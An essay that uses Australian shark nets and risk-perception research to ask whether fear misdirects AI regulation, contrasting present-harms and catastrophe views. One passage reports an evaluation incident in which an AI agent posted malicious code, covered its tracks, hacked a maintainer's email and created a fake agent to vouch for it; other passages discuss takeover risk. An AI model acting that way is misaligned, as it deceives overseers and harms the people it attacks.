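# Does fear of vivid dangers misdirect AI regulation? Evidence from shark nets and culls

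## Dread, rare events and shark control: the basic facts

Shark control programmes are government efforts to catch, kill or move sharks to protect people in the water. New South Wales began netting its beaches almost a century ago, Queensland followed in 1962, and South Africa also runs programmes. Shark bites are rare and horrible, and critics have long cited the nets as an example of governments acting on fear instead of statistics. People now make a similar complaint about artificial intelligence, arguing that vivid fears drawn from films or a few strange incidents push AI rules toward visible but minor dangers and away from larger ones.

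On 3 February 2025 a bull shark killed Charlize Zmuda, a 17-year-old student and volunteer lifeguard, as she swam at an unpatrolled stretch of Woorim Beach on Bribie Island, north of Brisbane. *Seventeen-year-old girl killed in shark attack at Bribie Island, north of Brisbane* (Dennis, 2025) reports that emergency services got the call just before 5 pm. The shark had bitten her upper right arm, and she died at the scene. Caboolture Today's *Teenager Charlize Zmuda killed in Bribie Island shark attack* counts hers as the third fatal attack in Australia that summer.

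Eighteen drumlines, which are baited hooks hanging from anchored floats, lay 300 to 350 metres off the beach. A contractor had serviced them two days earlier, and every hook carried bait. Queensland had also been testing drones to look for sharks, but the trial at Woorim ended the day before Zmuda died. The beach had no nets because strong tidal currents there twist and drag them. Coroner Carol Lee released her findings in September 2026. The Queenslander's *Shark attack plans ‘adequate’ despite teen girl’s death* (2026) reported that she judged the safety measures appropriate and closed the case without an inquest, while warning that nets and drumlines "do not provide an impenetrable barrier". Between January 2024 and March 2025, the Woorim hooks caught four sharks, two of them bull sharks.

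People will draw different lessons from this death, and a single death cannot settle which is right. Perhaps the hooks were useless, or perhaps the state should have kept the drones up for another week. The hooks may also have stopped one of those two bull sharks from biting somebody else, which nobody will ever know.

### Why some dangers feel worse than others

In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues measured how dangerous things feel to people, as distinct from how many people they kill. In *Rating the Risks* they asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, members of a business and service club, and risk experts. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as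 the lowest item.

The researchers then compared the scores with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed the deaths so closely that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean annual fatalities. Lay people's scores followed the deaths only moderately, even though all three lay groups put motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns near the top. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item on the list, while the experts put it far lower. The experts also thought swimming was more dangerous than the lay groups did.

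To find out what lay people were responding to, the team had everyone rate the same 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and how much they dread it. The two most predictive qualities were dread and the likelihood that a mishap would kill. These two, combined with people's own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one, predicted the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

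Because the qualities tended to occur together, the team could reduce them to two dimensions, which Slovic developed further in *Perception of risk* (1987). One is dread, the strong fear of dangers that feel uncontrollable, involuntary, and gruesome or catastrophic, however often they occur. The other is unfamiliarity, or how new, invisible or poorly understood a danger seems. Nuclear power rates high on both dimensions, while many familiar causes of death, including alcohol, bicycles and home swimming pools, rate low.

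Sharks were not among the 30 items, so their place on the map is an inference. Swimmers choose to enter the sea, and people know what a shark is, which should keep the unfamiliarity score low. The dread score is probably high, since Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* uses being eaten alive by a shark as its example of the dread factor. That dread does not make the public wrong, and Slovic did not treat dread as a mere mistake.

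### Availability, cascades and the price of a shock

Dread concerns how bad a danger feels, while the availability heuristic affects how likely it seems. This heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Gruesome, recent or widely reported events come to mind very easily, a quality called salience. Sharks have been highly salient since the film *Jaws* came out in 1975. *Increased shark bite survivability revealed by two centuries of Australian records* (Tucker, Santos and colleagues, 2022) attributes a dramatic rise in their reputation as man-eaters to the film.

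In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how individuals' mental shortcuts can lead to laws. The process, which they call an availability cascade, usually starts with a salient event. Suppose a shark kills a swimmer off a small seaside town, and a few residents say loudly that the bay has become dangerous. Others have no figures of their own, so they take their neighbours' alarm as evidence and adopt the belief, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Still others privately doubt it but keep quiet because they do not want to look callous in front of a grieving family, which is a reputational cascade. Each new voice puts the danger into conversation and the local paper again, which makes it easier to call to mind and so makes it seem more likely. Soon the council is under pressure to act, and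 a councillor who asks about the numbers risks their reputation.

Some people push this process along on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and find them in government, the media, business and charities. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most outlandish damages awards, and environmental groups publicise Chernobyl.

Joining an informational cascade can be rational, because a person who knows little does well to listen to others. Cascades can also do good, and Kuran and Sunstein credit them with overcoming public apathy about long-standing problems. So showing that a cascade produced a rule, whether for beaches or for software, does not show that the rule is bad.

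Probability neglect is a different failing, and a more stubborn one. A person in its grip reacts to how bad an outcome would be and gives little weight to how likely it is. The standard demonstration comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. One group heard that the chance was 1 per cent, another that it was 99 per cent. Two further groups faced the same odds of losing 20 dollars instead. These were the median answers:

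| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price people would pay to avoid losing money rose steeply with the probability of the loss. The price they would pay to avoid a shock barely rose, although the shock had become ninety-nine times as likely. When each price is divided by its probability, people facing a near-certain shock valued avoiding it at about 10 dollars, while those facing a remote chance behaved as if avoiding it were worth 700. People also overpaid a little to avoid the remote cash loss (a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 dollars is worth 20 cents), so some distortion of small chances is ordinary, but strong feeling made it much larger. The same pattern appeared with pleasant outcomes. Most people preferred cash to a kiss from a favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when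 the chance of either was tiny.

These were hypothetical questions put to individuals, so applying the results to a fisheries department is a guess. If the guess is right, better statistics should help someone who overestimates the odds, but will do much less for someone who already knows the odds and is not using them.

### How the gear works

A shark net is fixed fishing gear, meant to catch and kill large sharks so that fewer of them come near swimmers. Crews check it every two or three days. The Star's *Shark nets at Australian beaches spark controversy* likens the New South Wales nets to enormous volleyball nets, set about 500 metres offshore. Some of the beaches run for kilometres, and sharks can swim around the ends of the nets. According to the marine ecologist Robert Harcourt, many of the sharks caught were heading out to sea. A great white has to keep moving to breathe, so entanglement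 usually kills it. Fully sealed, fine-meshed enclosures also exist, but they survive only in calm water, which rules out most of Sydney's surf beaches.

A drumline uses a baited hook to catch the same animals. A large shark that takes the bait stays hooked until a contractor comes by and kills it or moves it elsewhere. A SMART (Shark Management Alert in Real Time) drumline adds a device that immediately signals a bite, and a crew goes out by boat to remove the hook, tag the shark and release it. The crew has roughly 30 minutes before the shark risks dying of exhaustion or suffocation, so the system suits only places that a boat can reach quickly.

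New South Wales nets 51 beaches and removes the nets for several months each year to protect migrating turtles. Queensland uses both nets and baited hooks at 80 beaches along 1,760 kilometres of coast, according to a study of the programme's catch records by Henderson, Gilby and colleagues (2024). About three quarters of the species the programme catches are not its targets. According to a government paper before the Queensland Parliament, the state will use catch-alert drumlines only where federal law or approvals require them. South Africa still nets beaches. The Star lists New Zealand, Hawaii and the French island of Réunion as places that have replaced nets with education, monitoring and non-lethal technology, though Hawaii mostly killed sharks with baited lines rather than nets.

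### How often sharks bite, and how often they kill

Australia averages around 20 shark attacks a year, two or three of them fatal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beachgoers in Australia rescue woman after shark attack at Sydney's Coogee Beach* (2026). In a population of some 28 million, that is about 0.7 attacks per million people and one death per 11 million each year. Similarly, Bradshaw, Meagher and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting potential future reduction in shark bites on people*, found that the rate is generally below one per million people a year, even in the regions with the most incidents. About 15 per cent of incidents worldwide are fatal, compared with 46 per cent on Réunion.

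These are base rates, meaning how often an event happens per year or per person, and they depend heavily on which people are counted. Dividing by the whole population includes people who never see the sea, and a daily surfer's risk is higher than the average suggests. Nobody has good figures for hours spent in the water. Most studies count only unprovoked bites, which exclude people who were fishing, spearing or feeding sharks at the time, and some include cases where the shark bit only the surfboard.

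Tucker and colleagues found that about a third of the unprovoked bites by bull, tiger and white sharks in Australian records up to 2018 were fatal. Bull sharks killed 60 of 157 people, tiger sharks 56 of 120, and white sharks 67 of 270. The true share is probably lower, since minor bites in the nineteenth century were seldom recorded. Among people bitten by white sharks, 88 per cent of those on a board, kayak or other craft survived, against 45 per cent of those in the water. Bull sharks inflicted 86 per cent of their bites in estuaries and rivers, so Zmuda's death off an island beach was unusual even for a bull shark attack.

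Recorded bites in Australia have risen since about 1990, but deaths have stayed fairly level. Tucker and colleagues suspect that much of the rise comes from better reporting.

### Three errors inside one word

People who call shark control an overreaction can mean at least three different things by it.

Critics of shark control may mean that governments targeted the wrong hazard. To support that charge, they have to show both that another danger, such as drowning, kills more people and that focusing on sharks reduced the attention or money given to that danger. If the shark money would otherwise have gone on roads or tax cuts, swimmers lost nothing by it.

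Or they may mean that governments chose a measure that does not work. Researchers still disagree about whether bites fell where the gear was installed by more than they would have fallen anyway. The rarity of the hazard is irrelevant here, because a useless net would be just as useless if sharks killed a thousand people a year.

The claim that fear misdirects shark policy may also mean that governments spent too much on a real hazard, even if the gear worked as intended. The number of deaths limits the benefit. If sharks kill two or three people a year in all of Australia, a perfect measure on every beach would save two or three lives a year. A hypothetical programme that cost 25 million dollars a year and prevented half of those deaths would spend about 20 million dollars per life saved, without counting prevented injuries or drowned dolphins.

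A government can commit any one of these errors without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. This matters because critics of AI rules mostly complain that the rules target the wrong hazard. A fatal bite at a netted beach is good evidence about nets, but it shows almost nothing about whether fear of sharks drew money away from a worse danger. At Woorim Beach, the hooks caught four sharks in fifteen months, which is weak evidence about whether they worked, since a small catch could mean bad hooks or few sharks. Neither that catch nor the coroner's finding that the precautions were appropriate shows whether Queensland would have saved more swimmers by paying for lifeguards at that unpatrolled beach.

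## Two opposite claims about which AI danger is overfeared

Critics who say AI rules target the wrong hazard disagree about which hazard that is. Some think lawmakers worry too much about machines escaping human control, and so neglect present AI harms such as fraud, biased decisions and fake sexual images. Others think lawmakers worry too much about those present harms because they are visible, and so neglect existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

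Both camps could use beach dangers to make their case. People worried about present harms could compare a rogue machine to a shark and biased software to drowning. People worried about catastrophe could compare a deepfake scandal to a shark and an AI takeover to a tsunami on a coast that has no record of one. Deregulators share the complaint about films but want fewer AI rules of any kind.

### Rogue machines in the headlines

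The diversion argument is based on the scarcity of attention. A newspaper has one front page, a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and human extinction makes a better headline than a faulty credit score. If the public debate is about whether machines will kill everyone, officials who want to look responsible will write rules about that, and rules to help people whose loan applications a computer wrongly rejected will have to wait.

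*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of harm that AI and automated systems have already caused. During the Slovak elections of 2023, fake audio imitating a candidate's voice went viral. A case in the Spanish town of Almendralejo involved fake sexual images and minors. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights because it was opaque and disproportionately targeted low-income communities. The paper also describes predictive policing software that learned from racially skewed records, and credit scoring that puts poorer applicants at a disadvantage. Many of these systems give the people they harm no good way to find out what happened or to appeal.

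The diversion argument also concerns motives. Technology executives have been prominent among those warning of extinction, and they have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about the ethics of their own products. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. It shifts attention from what the company has already done, which someone could sue it for, to what an unbuilt system might do. The resulting rules, such as licences for the most advanced models, may be easier for a rich company to comply with than for a small competitor.

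This suspicion fits some of the warnings better than others, as the calls for a halt in November 2026 show. It also cannot settle how big the danger is, because a danger may be real even if the people warning about it have a motive to exaggerate.

Ethicists who make the diversion argument do not always dismiss extinction risk either. Some want the threat from AI ranked alongside other threats to human survival, the good AI might do against those threats, and present-day harms. Eguiluz and colleagues go further, treating concern about extinction and concern about present harms as support for the same conclusion. They quote a well-known statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they suggest that neglecting governance now might endanger humankind.

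### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case against building policy around superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

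Their forecast depends on separating stages that people tend to treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product that a business can use. Adoption is the decision to use that product, after which the organisation slowly changes how it works. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not change the world as quickly. In one of their later examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years.

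If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change things slowly, much of the fear of rogue machines loses its basis, because people will have time to notice and correct what goes wrong. They also consider "superintelligence", as usually imagined, an incoherent idea, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up their premise fairly. A clever system still needs access, money, permission and people's cooperation, and institutions can withhold all four.

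Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, confining powerful models to a few approved companies concentrates power in those companies, and inequality is one of the most likely harms of a normal technology. They say that they are describing a median outcome and cannot be certain of it.

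Their position has since become more explicitly conditional. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress. In their 2025 essay, they had rejected such fast takeoffs and seen no need to plan for them. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of such a takeoff. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

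The same article charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks (regulation, habit, professional norms) that slow it down. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too, because they agree with the executives that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology. In the opposite corner are people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with this group, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of what goes wrong, and place themselves in the corner that takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

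Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. The rival approach, nonproliferation, tries to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. Suppose a model can find security holes in hospital software. Resilience means that hospitals fix their software, keep backups and practise working without computers. Nonproliferation means keeping the model from attackers, and it fails everywhere at once if a single copy leaks. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation "brittle" for this reason. They warn that governments which fail to invest heavily in resilience may have to take extraordinary action later, at greater cost and with less effect.

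"AI as normal technology" argues partly that policy targets the wrong hazard, but much of it argues that policy uses the wrong measures. It does not call for doing nothing, and it does not count against rules on present harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

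Not everyone who worries about present harms welcomes the label "normal technology". The education writer Audrey Watters rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a California State University series on AI in education. Critics who take catastrophe seriously object for the opposite reason. They accept that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argue that a gradual start does not show that its later effects will resemble those of electricity.

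### Hollywood, pauses and licences

Deregulators use the complaint about science fiction to argue against AI rules in general. An opinion writer for Fox News urges lawmakers to set aside the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film and its sequels. The writer argues that fictional machines run on energy and materials that do not exist, so rules designed for them will not suit real ones. Such rules, in this view, would sacrifice the benefits of real AI, including a forecast 15.7 trillion dollars for the world economy by 2030 and new ways to fight resistant bacteria.

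The writer's main evidence is that President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. In October 2023 Biden signed a sweeping executive order on AI. Reed told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

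This story is weak evidence. Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already worried, and nobody has shown that the film changed any line of the order. The writer's other example is weaker still. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in July 2023 that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" but already here. The writer takes this as confusing fiction with fact, although Blumenthal was explicitly distinguishing them.

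Legal critics of AI regulation make a more careful version of the case. They cite social science research suggesting that decades of films about murderous computers have encouraged audiences to view AI negatively. They say frightened people usually propose a pause on developing advanced AI, a legal moratorium, or a new agency to license it. They argue that a pause may be hard to lift because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement simply because it already exists, and that licences may stifle new ideas and make a country less competitive. They want policymakers to correct for the influence of fiction before making decisions.

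The point about status quo bias deserves the most weight because it does not depend on films having frightened people. New South Wales has been netting beaches for almost a century, so it is reasonable to worry that a precaution may outlast the reasons for it.

The link between films and calls for a pause is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the best-known call, an open letter in 2023, but it dislikes the association with the Terminator. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the group's futures director, Emilia Javorsky, recalls that when the group began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She objects that real AI systems have no malevolence. Films may still have prepared the audience for the group's message, since the same article mentions a University of Texas survey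 suggesting that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

The catastrophe camp makes the opposite claim, that the public and its representatives react to dangers they have already seen, while the largest danger from AI is one nobody has seen. Some of its members also think worries about the visible dangers are exaggerated. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (December 2026), Mounk interviewed Masley, a writer on AI safety who considers fears about AI's water use overblown.

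The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener supplied a theory of this kind of neglect. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, begins with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. According to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, societies can learn from that experience and organise to prevent a repeat. Herders who see the grass thin and have a bad year, for example, can agree on limits. When a catastrophe is both rare and enormous, societies have no such experience to learn from.

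Wiener gives three main reasons why people neglect such dangers. The first is the availability heuristic working in reverse, so that a disaster seems impossible when people can recall no examples of it. The second is mass numbing, in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims and may even shrink. The third is what he calls underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit makes a factory owner careful, but it does little to deter someone whose mistake would bankrupt any company many times over or destroy the courts.

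This reverses the pattern that Paul Slovic and his colleagues found for nuclear power, which frightened lay people far more than experts. Wiener argues that experts worry more than lay people about rare catastrophes. He also argues that the best case for acting in advance is that, with some dangers, nobody will be able to learn from a mistake. Advocates of precaution usually appeal to uncertainty, but almost every policy is uncertain, and most can proceed by trial and error. For example, a state can try a new kind of drumline for a season, count the bites and change its policy.

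He does not think this justifies every precaution. He warns about misplaced priorities and about measures that reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another. Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse that warning, since they fear that attempts to contain superintelligence would themselves cause harm.

AI is also a difficult case for the theory. People have no images of most unprecedented disasters, but films have depicted machine uprisings for decades. If availability alone determined how much people fear a danger, the public should overestimate this one.

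### When fiction makes a danger look silly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extinction risk from AI, had an answer to that puzzle long before there were AI rules to debate. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a film title.

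He writes that *The Terminator* is "not believed, but it is available". Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, when the machines launch a nuclear war in the Terminator films. But when people hear about a plan to build a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling something that happened in another country.

That matters more because storytellers have aims other than accurate forecasting. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning would be dull, even though that may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Stories also have to be specific. An author cannot write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20, so every plot is built from definite details, each of which makes the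 whole less likely.

Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a possibility. He treats the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition", one possibility among about 2 to the power of 100. A person would need about 98 bits of evidence before the idea was worth considering, at odds of around one to four. Five more bits would raise the odds to eight to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the right possibility to consider, and asking "The Matrix: yes or no?" skips that step. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted the possible futures.

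A deregulator could agree with all of this, but Yudkowsky thinks that the films lead people to dismiss the danger at least as much as to fear it. Starting from *The Matrix* makes people picture marching robots and a long war that humans might win, whereas a system much smarter than people might leave them no chance to fight. It also turns the discussion into entertainment. He suggests that making everyone begin by refuting *The Terminator* would be about the best way to get the public to ignore the problem. Once people agree that the film's robots are not coming, they may feel that they have dealt with the subject.

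So fiction could push policy in either direction, by frightening people or by making the danger look childish. Yudkowsky supports his side with anecdotes and reasoning, and the Fox News opinion writer uses an anecdote about a president. Neither shows which effect is stronger.

### The warnings of November 2026

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the case for worrying about catastrophe in *The Problem*, an introduction written for MIRI. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, citing the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They also argue that a system much smarter than people will probably pursue goals, and probably the wrong ones, because developers do not know how to instil the right ones. In their view, building such a system would be lethal,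 and only an aggressive policy response can prevent it. They believe that AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed".

In November 2026 two of the field's best-known researchers made much the same case to a general audience in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures. The speaker was Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

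Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-determination. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50% if development went on as fast as possible.

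Both men argued that scoring well in training does not mean a system has good intentions. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton's view that producing answers people like "is not the same" as pursuing the goals people intended. Hinton admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that smarter machines would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. His view is the direct opposite of "intelligence isn't power". He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and remarked that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

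Christiano's main illustration was an incident during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainer of the code got in the way, the agent covered its tracks, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

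Here a speaker uses a vivid incident to make catastrophe believable, which conflicts with the idea that visible incidents distract from catastrophe. He could defend this by saying that the incident is a small example of the larger danger. He told the audience that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. If he is right, fear of incidents like this one would lead lawmakers towards the larger danger. That defence does not cover fears about water use or fake audio, which are weak evidence of whether an AI would resist its operators.

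The following week, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that what had been a hypothetical future risk was now a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover within a year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also doubted that the companies' governance was mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

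He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that did not. As evidence of poor security, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. His proposal is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion that talk of extinction serves the companies, since he asks them to halt their most valuable work. A cynic could reply that a pause agreed among the leaders would protect their lead, but warnings meant to help sell a product would not normally include a demand to stop improving it.

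### What each camp has to show

The present-harms camp is right that fear misdirects the rules only if the danger of losing control of AI is small, present harms are larger, and attention to loss of control reduces attention to present harms. The catastrophe camp is right only if the same three conditions hold with the dangers swapped.

Calling the risk of an AI takeover small can mean that a takeover is unlikely, or that it is unlikely enough to offset the size of the disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at 8,000 expected deaths, so showing that a takeover is improbable does not settle whether people fear it too much. The normal-technology essay at least addresses how likely a takeover is. The arguments about conflicts of interest and films do not, since a danger can appear in films and still be real, as shark bites are.

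The two camps are comparing unlike things when they argue about which danger is larger. Present harms have victims a court can name, though many of these harms are spread thinly over people with little power to complain. The camps agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is. The catastrophe camp can therefore accept that deepfakes matter, as long as it shows that a takeover is likely enough to outweigh them.

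Both camps offer the least evidence for their claim that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Proof would be a bill that lawmakers dropped, or a regulator's staff who moved from one problem to the other. Heavy news coverage of one danger is only suggestive. Christiano and MIRI show that governments are unprepared, but not that fuss over chatbots is the cause. Worry about one danger may also increase worry about the other, a possibility that researchers have tested in experiments. If it does, both camps could be right that their own danger gets too little attention but wrong about the reason.

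Deregulators claim overspending, so they have to show that the rules cost more than the harm they prevent. They do not also have to show that the rules crowd out action on other dangers. The fact that a president watched a film is not enough to show that the rules cost too much.

### Where the camps part

- Does superior intelligence give a machine power over people, or can institutions withhold what it would need?
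- Will AI's effects spread over decades, leaving time to correct mistakes, or could AI that improves itself cut that time to months?
- Do films make people too afraid of rogue AI, or do they make a real danger look silly?
- Are today's incidents early samples of a catastrophe, or a separate set of problems?
- When a danger has no track record, whose judgement should count, and how much should it matter that some of the people warning about it work for the companies that build it?
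- Does attention to one AI danger take anything away from another?
- Which mistake would be harder to undo, a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary or the lack of one that turns out to be needed?

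## The case for taking public dread seriously

The camps in the AI dispute disagree about whose fear is misplaced, but they all treat misplaced fear as a fault. Paul Slovic, whose surveys showed that lay people and experts rank dangers differently, was more sympathetic to public fear. In *Perception of risk* he found "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes, and argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts because they include legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out. If he is right, a government that responds to dread may be acting sensibly even when the danger kills few people.

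### What a count of deaths leaves out

A town could lose ten people a year to motorcycling and another ten to a leaking chemical plant. The riders chose to ride, enjoy it and can slow down. The plant's neighbours never agreed to the leak, get none of the profits and can escape only by moving house. Although the death tolls are equal, most people would want the council to deal with the plant first. They would be giving weight to control, consent and fairness, and it is hard to see why that would be a mistake.

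Slovic's other quality is catastrophic potential. Suppose a different plant usually does no harm but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a thousand people. It also kills ten a year on average. But a town that loses a thousand people at once loses its doctors and teachers, and the neighbours who would have looked after the orphans, so the average understates the damage.

Shark bites meet few of these standards. Swimmers choose the risk and enjoy the swim, and sharks kill people one at a time. Only the horror of the death and the helplessness of the victim remain as reasons to take the dread seriously. Slovic's defence therefore supports some AI rules better than it supports shark nets. The Dutch families whom a welfare-fraud system singled out did not volunteer for it, and an AI takeover would affect billions of people who had no say in building the system.

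Cass Sunstein makes the main objection in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard, but he argues that people who barely distinguish a remote chance from a near-certain one are not using a richer idea of risk.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, tested this by asking Harvard law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others 1 in a million. Half the groups also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, the average offer fell from $241 for the larger risk to $59 for the smaller. With the gruesome description, it fell only from $250 to $212. Each group had 13 to 20 students, so the exact amounts mean little, but the pattern matches the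 electric-shock experiment.

An experiment by the risk-communication researcher Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, is more awkward for Slovic. It compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into basements. People's reactions to radon depended on the size of the risk, but they reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in a million risk. People can be blamed for nuclear waste but not for radon, so the qualities that Slovic defends seem to have led people to disregard the odds.

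Separating the weight of a death from its probability resolves part of the dispute. A public may decide that a death from a risk imposed by others counts five times as much as a death from a chosen risk, and experts have no special authority over that value judgement. But the weight multiplies the probability, so a risk ten times smaller should still cause about a tenth of the concern. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also mention another reading of the nuclear waste result, in which people want compensation for the outrage itself. A company that dumps waste beside a town has wronged the town, and making the risk ten times smaller does not make the wrong ten times smaller.

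Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that people's fears express their cultural values, so handing decisions to experts who weigh costs against benefits detaches the law from people's views of a good society. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that this cultural influence is a product of people's mental limits. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that nobody committed to democracy can dismiss popular fears on that ground. In shark control, values can settle how much a swimmer's death matters compared with a drowned dolphin's, but not whether a net keeps sharks away.

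Sunstein allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can put a probability on a danger, an exception that matters for AI. It hardly applies to sharks, because records of attacks go back two centuries.

### What a small accident can reveal

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident killed nobody at the time, but Slovic observed that it had enormous consequences for society, including stricter rules, stronger opposition to nuclear power and reactors around the world running below capacity. A train wreck that kills dozens of people has no comparable effect, because people understand trains. When people do not understand a system, they can see a small accident in it as a sign that much worse ones are coming, which Slovic called the accident's signal value.

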